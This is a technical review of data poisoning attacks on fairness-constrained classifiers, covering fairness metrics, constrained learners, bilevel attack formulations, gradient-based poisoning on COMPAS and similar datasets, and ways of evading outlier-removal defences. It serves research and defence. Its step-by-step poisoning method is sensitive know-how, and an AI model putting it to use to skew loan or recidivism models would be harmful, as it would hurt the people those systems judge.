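# Poisoning attacks on fair machine learning: demographic parity and equalized odds since 2019

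## Fairness constraints and data poisoning before 2020

Fair machine learning is the study of models whose decisions or mistakes are similar across groups of people, such as men and women. Most of the work is on binary classifiers, which take a person's recorded features and give one of two answers, such as "will repay" or "will default". A training program, called the learner, produces the classifier by fitting its parameters to past cases with known outcomes. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of these cases, and the learner, still running as designed, produces a different classifier.

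Researchers developed the main fairness constraints, and the methods for enforcing them, before 2019. In the same years, researchers studying data poisoning mostly tried to make classifiers inaccurate. Attacks on fairness began in 2020, and they used the mathematics of the earlier poisoning research to target those fairness constraints.

### Three rules and their gaps

Write S for the sensitive attribute, the feature such as race or sex that divides people into groups. Write Y for the true label, with 1 as the favourable outcome, and Ŷ for the classifier's prediction. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, is the rule that each group receives the favourable prediction at the same rate:

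Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives. Under equalized odds, people with the same true label face the same error rate whatever their group:

Pr(Ŷ ≠ y | S = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ ≠ y | S = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equal opportunity requires only the y = 1 half of equalized odds. Among people who would repay, each group must have the same chance of a loan, but the rule does not constrain lending to those who would default.

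Real classifiers seldom satisfy such equations exactly, so papers report a fairness gap, Δ. For demographic parity and equalized odds, Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, write it as

Δ(demographic parity) = | Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) |

Δ(equalized odds) = the larger, over y = 0 and y = 1, of | Pr(Ŷ ≠ y | S = 0, Y = y) − Pr(Ŷ ≠ y | S = 1, Y = y) |

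and the gap for equal opportunity is the y = 1 difference alone. Suppose a lender's classifier has judged 150 applicants:

| Group | True label | People | Predicted favourable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | repays (Y = 1) | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |
| S = 1 | defaults (Y = 0) | 40 | 14 | 0.35 |
| S = 0 | repays (Y = 1) | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
| S = 0 | defaults (Y = 0) | 30 | 3 | 0.10 |

Group S = 1 gets favourable predictions for 62 of 100 people and group S = 0 for 17 of 50, so the demographic parity gap is 0.62 − 0.34 = 0.28. The equal opportunity gap is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. The gap among defaulters is larger, at 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, so the equalized odds gap is 0.25. Because the three measures give different gaps for the same classifier, a report that it is "unfair by 0.1" means little unless the measure is given.

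The rules can also conflict. A perfect classifier would accept 60% of one group here and 40% of the other, which gives an equalized odds gap of zero and a demographic parity gap of 0.20. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity because it can rule out a perfect classifier. They add that a lender could satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each.

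Some papers divide the two acceptance rates instead of subtracting them. The disparate impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the other group's, which in the example is 0.34 / 0.62 ≈ 0.55. The usual threshold of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent for review a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of those guidelines, with action projected for November (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026). In machine learning the threshold is a convention regardless of its legal standing, and Solans,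 Biggio and Castillo (2020) adopted it for one of the first attacks in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*.

### Three ways to enforce a rule

A fairness-constrained learner minimises the same prediction loss as an unconstrained one, but only over classifiers whose fairness gap on the training data is at most a tolerance δ. A smaller δ makes the constraint stricter. Later attacks targeted three ways of building such a learner.

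The obstacle to doing it directly is that acceptance rates are counts. A small shift of the decision boundary changes no rate at all until the boundary passes a person, and then the rate jumps, which gives an optimiser nothing to follow. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, replaced the rates with something smoother: the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the signed distance from the boundary. For a linear classifier with parameters θ, which predicts the favourable label when θᵀx is at least zero, the learner minimises its usual loss subject to

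| (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) θᵀxᵢ | ≤ c

where N is the number of training cases, s̄ the average of S over them, and c a threshold that the user picks. The problem stays convex, so standard solvers can find its optimum, and the finished classifier does not need S to make a decision.

The covariance is only a proxy for demographic parity. With two groups, it is proportional to the difference between their average signed distances from the boundary, so it can be zero even when the groups receive favourable decisions at different rates. For example, one group might have four people at distances +1, +1, +1 and −3, and the other group four people at −1, −1, −1 and +3. Both groups average zero, so the covariance is zero, yet three-quarters of the first group and one-quarter of the second receive the favourable decision. Lowering c usually brings the rates closer together, but c does not bound the demographic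 parity gap.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) constrains the rates themselves by treating fair training as a game between two players. One player proposes a classifier. The other sets a penalty λ on each fairness constraint and raises it wherever the last proposal broke the constraint. The first player then turns the current penalties into a cost for each training case and minimises the total cost, using any ordinary learner that accepts weighted cases. Averaged over many rounds, the play approaches an equilibrium. The output is a randomised classifier that draws one of the proposals for each prediction.

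Two details of the method matter for attacks. First, the cost of a favourable prediction for someone in group a includes the term λₐ/pₐ, where pₐ is the group's share of the training data. Under equalized odds, the divisor is the share of people in the same cell, meaning those with the same group and label. For a given penalty, a case from a small group or cell therefore changes the costs more than a case from a large one. In the loan example, the smallest cell holds 20 of the 150 people. Second, Agarwal and colleagues apply the tolerance to the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate, not between the two groups' rates. In the example, the groups' rates differ by 0.28, but the largest deviation from the overall rate of 0.53 is 0.19. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of data sheets on bias-mitigation tools, accordingly lists the limit on the difference between two groups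 as twice the chosen bound for one common implementation.

Hardt and colleagues leave training unchanged and correct the classifier's predictions afterwards. As *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) describes the method, the corrected classifier uses only the original prediction and the person's group, and gives the favourable prediction with a fixed probability for each combination of the two. With two possible predictions and two groups, there are four probabilities, and a small linear program finds the values that satisfy equalized odds at the lowest expected loss.

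In the loan example, the solution keeps each favourable prediction in group S = 1 with probability 40/41 and leaves the unfavourable ones unchanged. In group S = 0, it keeps every favourable prediction and reverses each unfavourable one with probability 11/41. Repayers in both groups then get a loan with probability 0.78 and defaulters with probability 0.34. Expected mistakes rise from 35 to about 41. Most of the equality comes from making the predictions for group S = 0 worse, since its defaulters previously got loans 10% of the time.

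Hardt and colleagues proved that the correction yields the most accurate fair classifier when it starts from the best possible score, a graded estimate of how likely each person is to repay. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) shows that the correction can fail even when it starts from a predictor that is optimal for the 0-1 loss (a count of mistakes) or for the hinge loss that support vector machines use.

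### From the training data to new people

All three methods use the training data. The covariance is an average over training cases, and the game penalises violations among training cases. Hardt and colleagues compute their linear program from the joint distribution of prediction, group and label. They assume this distribution is known and do not account for the error in estimating it.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a classifier's fairness violation among new people exceeds the permitted amount by no more than an error term. For most families of classifiers, this term varies inversely with the square root of the number of training cases in the group (for equalized odds, the number in the group with a given label), so it is twice as large for a group with a quarter as many cases. Their experiments are consistent with the theory. On four datasets, with a quarter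 of each held out for testing, almost every method they tried reduced the disparity substantially, and post-processing left disparities that they could not distinguish from zero.

The theorem holds when the training cases come from the same population as the people the classifier will later be used on. Poisoning breaks that assumption, even though the learner still calculates correctly. If ten records of people in group S = 0 who repay and are accepted are added to the table, and the loan classifier stays the same, it now accepts 24 of the 30 repaying people in that group, or 0.80. The measured equal opportunity gap falls to zero, but the gap among real applicants is still 0.10. A learner with a tolerance of zero would therefore pass this classifier as fair under equal opportunity.

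Four datasets recur in the experiments on such attacks:

- COMPAS takes its name from a commercial risk score used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the records, and the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Race is the usual sensitive attribute. Agarwal and colleagues used 7,918 cases, restricted to black and white defendants.
- Adult holds 48,842 census records. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, usually with sex as the sensitive attribute.
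- German Credit holds 1,000 loan applicants whom a bank classed as good or bad risks.
- Drug Consumption holds survey answers from 1,885 people about their personality and their use of drugs.

Results on COMPAS are not always comparable across papers. For example, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that classifiers on COMPAS and Adult did little better than always predicting the more common label. They therefore separated out the cases that were hardest for a trained model to classify before forming their clean training and test sets.

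Their unattacked runs also give a baseline for judging attacks. On COMPAS, the average test gap was 0.21 for the unconstrained model, 0.07 for post-processing with a tolerance of zero, and 0.06 for the reductions method with an equalized odds tolerance of 0.01. Both methods removed most of the gap, but the reductions method's test gap was still about six times its tolerance with no attacker present. A test gap above the tolerance δ is therefore weak evidence of a successful attack unless the same learner has a clearly smaller gap when trained on clean data.

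### What a poisoner knows and can do

A description of a poisoning attack must specify the attacker's knowledge, powers and budget. In Solans and colleagues' white-box setting, the attacker knows the training data, the features and the learning algorithm. Their black-box attacker has only a separate sample from the same population, uses it to train a surrogate for the target model, and optimises the poison against the surrogate in the hope that it will also damage the target. Chang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the clean data, the type of model, the training settings and the fairness constraint. The usual justification for such assumptions is that a system should be secure even against someone who has all this information.

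Attackers' powers vary more. Poisoning can mean inserting, changing or deleting records, and the strongest attackers can write any records they like. Chang and colleagues considered this unrealistic for cases like loan applications, where an insider can more easily choose which files reach the training set than forge one. In their adversarial sampling attack, the attacker only chooses which genuine examples to include. In adversarial labelling, the attacker may also flip the labels of the chosen examples. An attacker limited to sampling adds nothing false, so checking each record would turn up no forgery.

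The poisoning budget ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. At ε = 0.1, the attacker adds 15 poisoned records to the lender's 150 clean ones, so the poisoned records make up one-eleventh of the total.

The attacker's task has the form of a bilevel problem, one optimisation inside another. Let D be the clean training data, P the poison, L the learner's loss and A whatever the attacker wants to increase, measured on clean cases:

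choose P, with |P| = ε|D|, to maximise A(θ*),

where θ* minimises L(θ; D ∪ P)

and, if the learner is fairness-constrained, Δ(θ*; D ∪ P) ≤ δ

The attacker solves the outer problem and the learner solves the inner one. The poison affects A only through the parameters θ* that the learner arrives at, so evaluating any candidate P requires working out which parameters the learner would reach with P in its training data. Exact solutions are infeasible in practice, and the fairness constraint makes the inner problem harder still. The attacks differ largely in how they approximate the inner problem.

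### Two forerunners

A natural defence against poisoning is to discard records that look odd. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested this with five automatic detectors. Each flagged a different kind of point: those far from the centre of their class, those far from that centre along the line joining the two class centres, those badly fitted by a first model, those outside the main directions of variation in the data, and those far from their nearest neighbours. The defender discarded 5% of each class, and the attacker could add at most 3%. None of the older attacks tested got past the detectors.

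Koh and colleagues designed attacks that evade detectors in two ways. The first is to place poisoned points in a tight cluster, which looks normal to a detector that checks for near neighbours. They proved that clustering need not weaken the attack. Against a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, under mild conditions, two distinct points, one per class and suitably repeated, can produce any parameters that a more scattered attack could. The second applies to detectors that rely on class centres, which a few points barely move. Here they wrote the detector's limits into the bilevel problem as constraints on the poisoned points P. They solved this problem approximately in three ways, including an influence attack that follows an estimated gradient of the test loss, which later work adapted to target fairness. With 3% poison, the error of a linear support vector machine rose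 from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

That attacker was strong, with advance access to the test set, and the defences were purely statistical, so a person reading the poisoned emails might well have noticed them. The experiments did not involve fairness. They show that outlier removal is not a reliable defence, and that stronger regularisation, which limits the influence of any single point, can make matters worse because the learner then fits the few poisoned points less closely.

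The other forerunner, *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella, 2018), used the same mathematics to make a film recommender fairer. It added "antidote" data, which are ratings from invented users, to improve fairness for the real ones. The recommender represents each user and each film by a short vector and predicts a rating from the product of the two. The invented ratings shift the film vectors, which changes the predictions for everyone. The method computes how changing each invented rating would affect the unfairness measure, moves the rating a step in the direction that reduces unfairness, cuts it back to the permitted range, refits the recommender and repeats.

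Unfairness here meant unequal prediction error. In a test on the MovieLens data with a fifth of the ratings held back, invented users were added to reduce this unfairness. Adding 0.5% as many invented users as real ones cut the variance in error between film genres on the held-back ratings from 0.0088 to 0.0035. Results were less consistent for the variance between individual users. At a budget of 2%, the full method, started from random ratings, slightly raised the held-back variance from 0.1087 to 0.1157. A crude shortcut, which copied one invented user with only extreme ratings, lowered it to 0.0800. Reducing unfairness on the training ratings evidently did not guarantee a reduction on new ones.

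The same procedure could also be used to do harm. Rastegarpanah and colleagues point out that changing a sign turns minimising into maximising, and they tested both directions on another measure, the spread of predicted ratings across users. They did not try to make the recommender less fair, and no learner in their experiments had a fairness constraint.

### Three aims that papers often merge

An attacker targeting fairness can set up the bilevel problem in different ways, and the literature tends to group the resulting attacks together. For example, Van and colleagues list the attack by Solans and colleagues among attacks on fair models, although the learner in that attack's inner problem has no fairness constraint.

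An attack to make an unconstrained learner unfair uses a gap between groups on clean data as A and drops the constraint. A successful attack can do real harm, since many deployed classifiers have no fairness constraint, but it breaks no fairness guarantee because the learner had none.

To destroy the accuracy of a constrained learner, an attacker takes A to be the prediction loss on clean data, with the constraint in force. Chang and colleagues formulate this objective. The learner still satisfies the constraint but makes more errors. The damage specific to fairness is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of an unconstrained learner facing an attacker with the same powers and budget.

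To break a constrained learner's fairness on new data, the attacker takes A to be the gap on clean data, while the learner limits the gap on its poisoned training data to δ. Of the three aims, only this one defeats the purpose of the constraint, because the classifier passes the learner's fairness check but is unfair to new people.

Papers that pursue the last two aims at once need to report both accuracy and the test gap, because either measure alone can be misleading. For example, an attack that makes a constrained learner give everyone the same answer ruins it as a classifier but also brings all three fairness gaps to zero.

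## Gradient-based attacks on disparity between groups (2020)

In April 2020 Solans and colleagues released an attack that makes an ordinary, unconstrained classifier treat groups less equally. Their motivating cases include a developer who samples the training data for a recidivism tool to disadvantage one group, and a few ill-intentioned people who answer an online survey that later becomes training data. They add that the same method can estimate the worst harm that honest mistakes could cause, such as when annotators consistently mislabel images of people with a certain skin colour.

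In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) moved poisoned records step by step along a gradient to raise a classifier's test error. In 2020, Solans, Biggio and colleagues used the same procedure to increase disparity between groups instead.

### A loss that grows with disparity

The attacker wants to lower the disparate impact ratio, the unprivileged group's acceptance rate over the privileged group's. Because acceptance rates change only in jumps, the ratio has no useful gradient. Solans and colleagues replace it with a smooth loss on a clean validation set. They ignore the true labels in that set and write in new ones: every unprivileged person gets the favourable label, +1, and every privileged person gets the unfavourable label, −1. With p unprivileged and m privileged people, the attacker maximises

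A(θ) = Σₖ ℓ(xₖ, +1; θ) + λ Σⱼ ℓ(xⱼ, −1; θ), with λ = p/m

where k runs over the unprivileged people, j runs over the privileged people, and ℓ is the prediction loss for one person. An unprivileged person adds most to A when the classifier rejects them, and a privileged person adds most when the classifier accepts them. Increasing A therefore tends to push the numerator of the ratio down and the denominator up.

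The weight λ stops the larger group from dominating. The lender's table has 50 applicants in the unprivileged group and 100 in the privileged group, so λ is 0.5. Dividing A by p then turns both sums into group averages, so each group counts equally.

If ℓ simply counted mistakes, its average would be one minus the acceptance rate for the unprivileged group and the acceptance rate itself for the privileged group. For the lender, these add up to 0.66 + 0.62 = 1.28, which is one plus the demographic parity difference of 0.28. The attacker is therefore maximising a smoothed version of the difference between the rates. This difference can grow while the ratio of the rates improves. If the two acceptance rates rise from 0.34 and 0.62 to 0.50 and 0.85, for example, the difference grows from 0.28 to 0.35 but the ratio improves from 0.55 to 0.59. Because of the smoothing, A can also grow when the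 classifier only becomes more confident in decisions it was already making.

On a problem with two features, Solans and colleagues mapped A and the ratio for every position of a single poisoned point. The map of A was a smoother approximation of the map of the ratio, and moving the point to increase A lowered the ratio. But one point had little effect, since the colour scale for the ratio runs only from about 0.165 to 0.174.

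Solans and colleagues wanted to leave accuracy largely intact, but A contains no term for it. The learner protects accuracy because it still has to fit the clean records, which outnumber the poisoned ones.

### How moving a record moves the classifier

The attacker holds the poisoned record's label fixed and adjusts its features, x_c, using the gradient of the attack objective A with respect to x_c. A depends on x_c only through the trained parameters θ*, and there is usually no formula for θ* as a function of x_c, so the attacker finds the derivative of θ* with respect to x_c by implicit differentiation.

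Let L(θ, x_c) be the learner's training loss with the poisoned record included. Training ends at a minimum, where the gradient is zero:

∇_θ L(θ*, x_c) = 0

This equation holds wherever the attacker puts the record, because the learner retrains each time. A small move of x_c changes the left-hand side directly, and it also changes it indirectly by shifting θ*. The two changes must cancel. Differentiating with respect to x_c gives

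M + Jᵀ H = 0

Here M = ∇_x ∇_θ L is the direct effect of moving the record on the training gradient. H = ∇²_θ L is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves. J = ∂θ*/∂x_c is the unknown response of the parameters. Solving for it gives Jᵀ = −M H⁻¹, and the chain rule then yields

∇_x A = Jᵀ ∇_θ A = −M H⁻¹ ∇_θ A

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇_θ A is the direction of parameter change that raises the disparity loss fastest. H⁻¹ adjusts that direction for how strongly the training data constrain each parameter, and M converts the result into a change to the record. Only ∇_θ A is specific to fairness. An attacker who wanted to cause ordinary errors would use the same M and H but keep the true labels in the validation set.

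This is the whole gradient for a linear classifier. A support vector machine with a kernel draws curved boundaries by comparing new cases with selected training cases. Its gradient needs an extra term because the poisoned record can become one of those selected cases.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) gives both matrices for logistic regression. Leaving out the intercept, they are

H = C Σᵢ zᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ + I

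M = C [ y_c(σ_c − 1) I + z_c θx_cᵀ ]

where σᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to record i's own label, zᵢ = σᵢ(1 − σᵢ), I is the identity matrix, and C sets how much the data count relative to the regulariser. The identity matrix in H comes from the regulariser, and it ensures that H has an inverse.

The derivation requires a learner whose training loss has an invertible Hessian H and, in practice, is convex, so that a zero gradient guarantees a global minimum. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) adds that training must run to high precision, since otherwise the gradient isn't zero and the formula is inaccurate. Inverting H takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. An attacker can save much of that time by solving Hv = ∇_θ A for v and then computing −Mv, instead of inverting H. The computation is fast with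 the 18 features that Solans and colleagues had for COMPAS but impractical for a large neural network, and they left neural networks to later work.

### Climbing the gradient inside a box

With the gradient in hand, the attack is a short loop, known as projected gradient ascent:

1. Pick a genuine record at random, copy it and flip its label.
2. Train the classifier on the clean data plus this record.
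3. Compute the gradient of A and move the record's features a small step along it.
4. Reset any feature that has left its permitted range to the nearest limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until A has almost stopped changing.

The ranges in step 4 form a box constraint, a lower and an upper bound for each feature that keeps the poison within the values seen in the training data. This restriction is weak because it limits each feature separately, so the finished record may combine values that no real person has, such as the lowest age in the data with the longest criminal history. It also allows fractional counts, such as 2.4 juvenile felonies. Solans and colleagues describe their attack as only barely constrained and suggest tighter rules, such as a maximum distance from the starting record, for later study. Their attacker must still be able to insert forged records.

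Step 1 flips the label because a record that the model already classifies correctly has almost no influence on the model. Suppose logistic regression gives a record's own label a probability of 0.99. The factor σ_c − 1 in the first term of M is then −0.01, and the second term is also small because z_c is 0.0099. The gradient is therefore close to zero, and the record hardly moves. With the label flipped, σ_c becomes 0.01 and the first term is 99 times as large.

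In a support vector machine, a training record far on the correct side of the decision boundary has no influence on the model. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) also starts from a cloned point with its label flipped, and warns that a badly placed point can lose its influence during gradient ascent, which stops the attack from improving further.

The loop optimises one record. With a larger budget, the attacker can insert a set of flipped records and pass over it repeatedly, adjusting one record at a time while the others stay fixed. Adding records in sequence and optimising each one once is faster but usually gives a worse result, because a record that was well placed when it was added may not be after later additions.

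### Results on synthetic data and COMPAS

Solans and colleagues first used synthetic data to control how unequal the groups were before any attack. Each dataset had 2,000 points with two ordinary features and a sensitive attribute, which they left out of the optimisation. They assigned labels at random, drew the features from a different normal distribution for each label, and made group membership depend on the features. They shifted the centre of one distribution to create ten levels of separation, from 0 to 9, with different shares of favourable labels in the two groups. Half the points were for training, 30% for the attacker's validation set and 20% for testing. The targets were logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, and each result is an average over ten runs.

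Solans and colleagues plot the signed demographic parity difference, which they found more convenient to display than the ratio that motivated the attack. They also plot the average odds difference, which is the mean of the gaps between the groups in false-positive rate and true-positive rate. This is a weaker measure than the equalized odds gap because it can be zero for a very unequal classifier if the two gaps have opposite signs. For the lender, the average odds difference is (0.25 + 0.10)/2 = 0.175, while the equalized odds gap is 0.25.

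Both the white-box attack and the attack through a surrogate model increased disparity in every setting and moderately reduced accuracy. Disparity increased more on datasets with large separation, where there was already a disparity before the attack.

The attack's effect on individual error rates is less clear. On the synthetic data, the privileged group's false-positive rate rose, so more privileged people with an unfavourable label got a favourable prediction. The unprivileged group's false-negative rate fell, so more unprivileged people with a favourable label got a favourable prediction too. Disparity grew only because the first change was larger than the second. On COMPAS, Solans and colleagues state that the unprivileged group's false-negative rate rose, as the loss was designed to achieve. They plotted this rate for the synthetic data but omitted the COMPAS plot for brevity, so the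 paper has no curve to support the COMPAS claim.

The two accounts may both be right, since the datasets differ, but the explanation for the first is doubtful. Solans and colleagues attribute the fall in false negatives to the attack's aim of preserving accuracy, but A has no term for preserving accuracy. A simpler possibility is that the poison moved the boundary so that the classifier accepted more people, with most of the extra acceptances in the privileged group. The parity difference would then grow, while the disparate impact ratio might hardly fall or might even rise, as in the numerical example above.

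The real-data experiments used COMPAS records of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, with rearrest within two years as the label and poisoning budgets from 5% to 30%. Disparity rose with the amount of poison in both the white-box and surrogate settings, with a smaller effect on accuracy. The white-box attack followed a steady trend, but the surrogate attack became erratic above about 20% poison. It produced a more unfair model in some cases and a steep loss of accuracy that anyone monitoring the system would notice.

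Solans and colleagues also ran an older attack, designed only to cause errors, on the same logistic regression. It changed fairness far less than their own attack did. This comparison is a useful control because any poisoning that damages a classifier might damage it unevenly across groups. Here, most of the disparity came from the attacker's choice of loss. Evidence for the size of the effect is still limited, since the paper gives curves on one real dataset and no significance tests.

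Every target in these experiments was unconstrained, so the attack broke no fairness guarantee.

### Transfer to other models

In another test on COMPAS, Solans and colleagues optimised the poisoned data against logistic regression and then trained five other kinds of model on it. Averaged over five runs, the attack had a strong effect on logistic regression, on support vector machines with linear and curved boundaries, and on naive Bayes, a probabilistic classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. It had a limited effect on decision trees and on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees.

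The paper does not explain the pattern, but the analysis in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* suggests a reason. When an attacker moves a record a fixed distance along the surrogate's gradient, the damage to the target is, to a first approximation, the damage a white-box attacker could do multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The attack therefore loses nothing when the gradients point the same way and has no first-order effect when they are at right angles. A linear support vector machine and logistic regression both fit a single straight boundary to the same features, so their gradients should be fairly well aligned. A decision tree has no comparable gradient because it splits the data on one feature at a time and its predictions change in jumps.

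The same analysis shows that strongly regularised target models have smaller gradients and are less affected by a given amount of poison. A result for one logistic regression may therefore not hold for another with a different regulariser, which is relevant to the re-test that followed.

### A re-test on constrained learners

Researchers who proposed rival attacks later in 2020 compared them with this one. In a master's thesis at UCLouvain, *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Ruiz Guinazu (2026) tested it and an attack that flips group labels on learners that do have a fairness constraint.

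The thesis compares three classifiers: plain logistic regression, logistic regression with the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, and a maximum-entropy model by Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues. The covariance constraint limits the difference between the groups' average signed distances from the decision boundary. The maximum-entropy model chooses the most uncertain predicted probabilities that still reproduce the observed relations between features and labels, and it is equivalent to logistic regression when it has no fairness constraint. With two groups, its fairness constraint limits the difference between their average predicted probabilities.

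Ruiz Guinazu used five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, and a survey of American law students. Five-fold cross-validation gave 25 combinations of dataset and fold. He trained the three models on each combination with no poison and with poisoning budgets of 1%, 5% and 15%. He always optimised the poison against plain logistic regression.

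| Model | Demographic parity gap on test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | no significant change | no significant change |
| Covariance constraint | rose from about 0.074 to 0.215 at 15% poison | flat or slightly higher |
| Maximum entropy | 0.063 at 15% poison | fell at every budget |

Poisoning removed nearly all the fairness that the covariance constraint had added. The constrained model's gap was 0.215, close to the average of about 0.23 for plain logistic regression on clean data across the five datasets. This loss of fairness did not show in its accuracy. The maximum-entropy model had a significantly smaller gap than the covariance-constrained model at every budget, but its accuracy on the law school data dropped from about 0.80 to 0.73.

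The difference plausibly arises because signed distances, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit, though the thesis did not test this. A few extreme records can shift a group's average distance a long way, and the learner can then satisfy the covariance constraint while accepting the groups at very different rates. A single record can shift an average probability only slightly.

The figure of 0.063 does not show that the maximum-entropy model resists poisoning. On the bank data, the attack moved the signed difference between the groups from about −0.15 to +0.09. The absolute gap shrank, but the model had changed considerably and now put a different group at a disadvantage. Over all the datasets, 1% and 5% poison made the model's gap significantly smaller than it was on clean data, so an attacker who meant to widen the gap would have failed.

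From the null result on plain logistic regression, Ruiz Guinazu concludes that the vulnerability comes exclusively from enforcing fairness. That goes too far. Solans and colleagues had moved plain logistic regression on COMPAS, one of the same datasets, and several features of the re-test made its attack weaker or harder to detect:

- Each run optimised a single point, where the original method adjusts a whole set. The thesis does not explain how one point fills a budget of 1% to 15%. If the point was repeated, all the poison had one position and one label, whereas the proof by Koh and colleagues that a few repeated points suffice requires a point from each class.
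- The largest budget was 15%, half the maximum in the original experiments.
- The significance tests rank the budgets across all 25 combinations. If poison raises the signed parity difference on some datasets and lowers it on others, the changes offset each other and the tests find nothing.
- The thesis codes the unprivileged group as 0 when it describes the attack and the protected group as 1 when it describes the data. If that mismatch carried over into the code, the attack was pushing in favour of the group it was supposed to harm.

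The original experiments used only one real dataset and no significance tests, so the size of the effect on plain models remains uncertain. The evidence that the effect exists is still stronger than the null result, because a weak version of an attack can easily fail where a stronger one succeeds.

These objections weaken the comparison between models less. All three models were tested on the same folds, with poison optimised against the same plain surrogate. Poison that did not consistently shift plain logistic regression nearly tripled the gap of the covariance-constrained model. This is good evidence that the constraint itself can make a model more vulnerable, at least to poison of this kind.

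The poison defeated the constraint's purpose, since the constrained learner had a much larger test gap after training on poisoned data than on clean data. If the solver worked correctly, though, the attack broke no formal guarantee, because the constraint limits only a covariance on the training data, poison included, and not the demographic parity gap. The attacker did this damage using a surrogate with no constraint. An attacker who built the constraint into the inner problem could choose poison for the constrained learner.

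## Attacks on learners constrained to equalized odds (2020)

In June 2020, two months after Solans and colleagues released their attack on unconstrained classifiers, Chang and colleagues released an attack on learners that must satisfy equalized odds on their training data. The attack includes this constraint in its inner problem. Their stated aim was to lower accuracy, and they asked whether an attacker could do more damage to such a learner than to an unconstrained one. They also found that the attacked models became less fair on clean test data, although the attack does not optimise for that.

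### Why a small cell gives the attacker leverage

Equalized odds compares error rates between cells (people with the same group and label), and in a small cell a few records can change the error rate a great deal. Suppose the clean training data hold 1,000 records, and a classifier gets all of them right:

| Group | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | 320 | 300 |
| Smaller | 40 | 340 |

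The attacker adds 100 hard examples to the cell of 40. Each is a person from the smaller group with a positive label but features that resemble those of people with a negative label. If the classifier gets all 100 wrong, its accuracy on the 1,100 records falls by about 9 percentage points. An unconstrained learner can still output this classifier. But the smallest cell now holds 140 records, and the classifier gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 71%. The error rate for positive records in the larger group is still zero, so the equalized odds gap on the training data is 0.71.

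No other 100 records could widen the gap further. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, consider a training set in which a share α of the records is corrupt and a group's positive records make up a share r of the clean data. They prove that the attacker can change the group's measured true-positive rate by at most

α / ((1 − α) r + α)

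With α = 100/1,100 and r = 0.04, the limit is 0.71. For the larger group's cell, where r = 0.32, it is 0.24.

A learner with a tolerance of zero has to remove the gap. It could fit the added records, but it would then misclassify many of the negative people they resemble. It could also raise the larger group's error rate to match the smaller group's. Exact post-processing does this here by leaving the smaller group's predictions alone and reversing 71% of the larger group's positive predictions at random, because any other available correction would cause more mistakes on the training data.

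The corrected classifier has no gap on the poisoned training data, but it misclassifies 229 of the 1,000 clean people, all of them in the larger group, so accuracy falls from 100% to 77%. The gap among clean people is 0.71 because the classifier is still correct for all 40 positive members of the smaller group but wrong for most positive members of the larger group. An unconstrained learner that ignored the same poison would still have perfect accuracy and no gap.

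### Why the constraint makes the problem harder

Against an unconstrained learner with a convex loss, the attacker can replace the inner problem with the condition that the training gradient is zero, as Solans and colleagues did. This does not work against a constrained learner, because its solution is usually a point where reducing the loss further would break the constraint, and the gradient of the loss is not zero there. Optimality conditions for constrained problems exist, but they require the constraint to change smoothly with the parameters. The equalized odds gap is a difference between error rates, which change in jumps and are not convex in the parameters.

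A record's effect on the gap also depends on the other records in its cell. In the example, the first hard record raises the smallest cell's error rate from 0 to 1/41, or by 2.4 percentage points, while the hundredth raises it by only 0.2 points. By contrast, the prediction loss on a poisoned set is the sum of the losses on its points, so an attacker can rank candidates one at a time.

### Approximating the attacker's objective

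Chang and colleagues make the attacker's problem solvable by replacing its objective twice. The attacker wants to raise the loss on new people. Chang and colleagues first replace this with the loss on the clean training data, and then with a larger quantity, the loss on the clean and poisoned data together, divided by the number of clean points n. The attacker then maximises the same quantity that the learner minimises.

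The combined loss is close to the clean loss only if the model fits the poisoned points well, and in the experiments it did not. With 10% poison in the COMPAS data, a learner with δ = 0.01 classified about 20% of the poisoned points correctly, and an unconstrained learner almost none. The objective therefore counts errors on the poisoned points toward the attack's success, even though those errors harm nobody.

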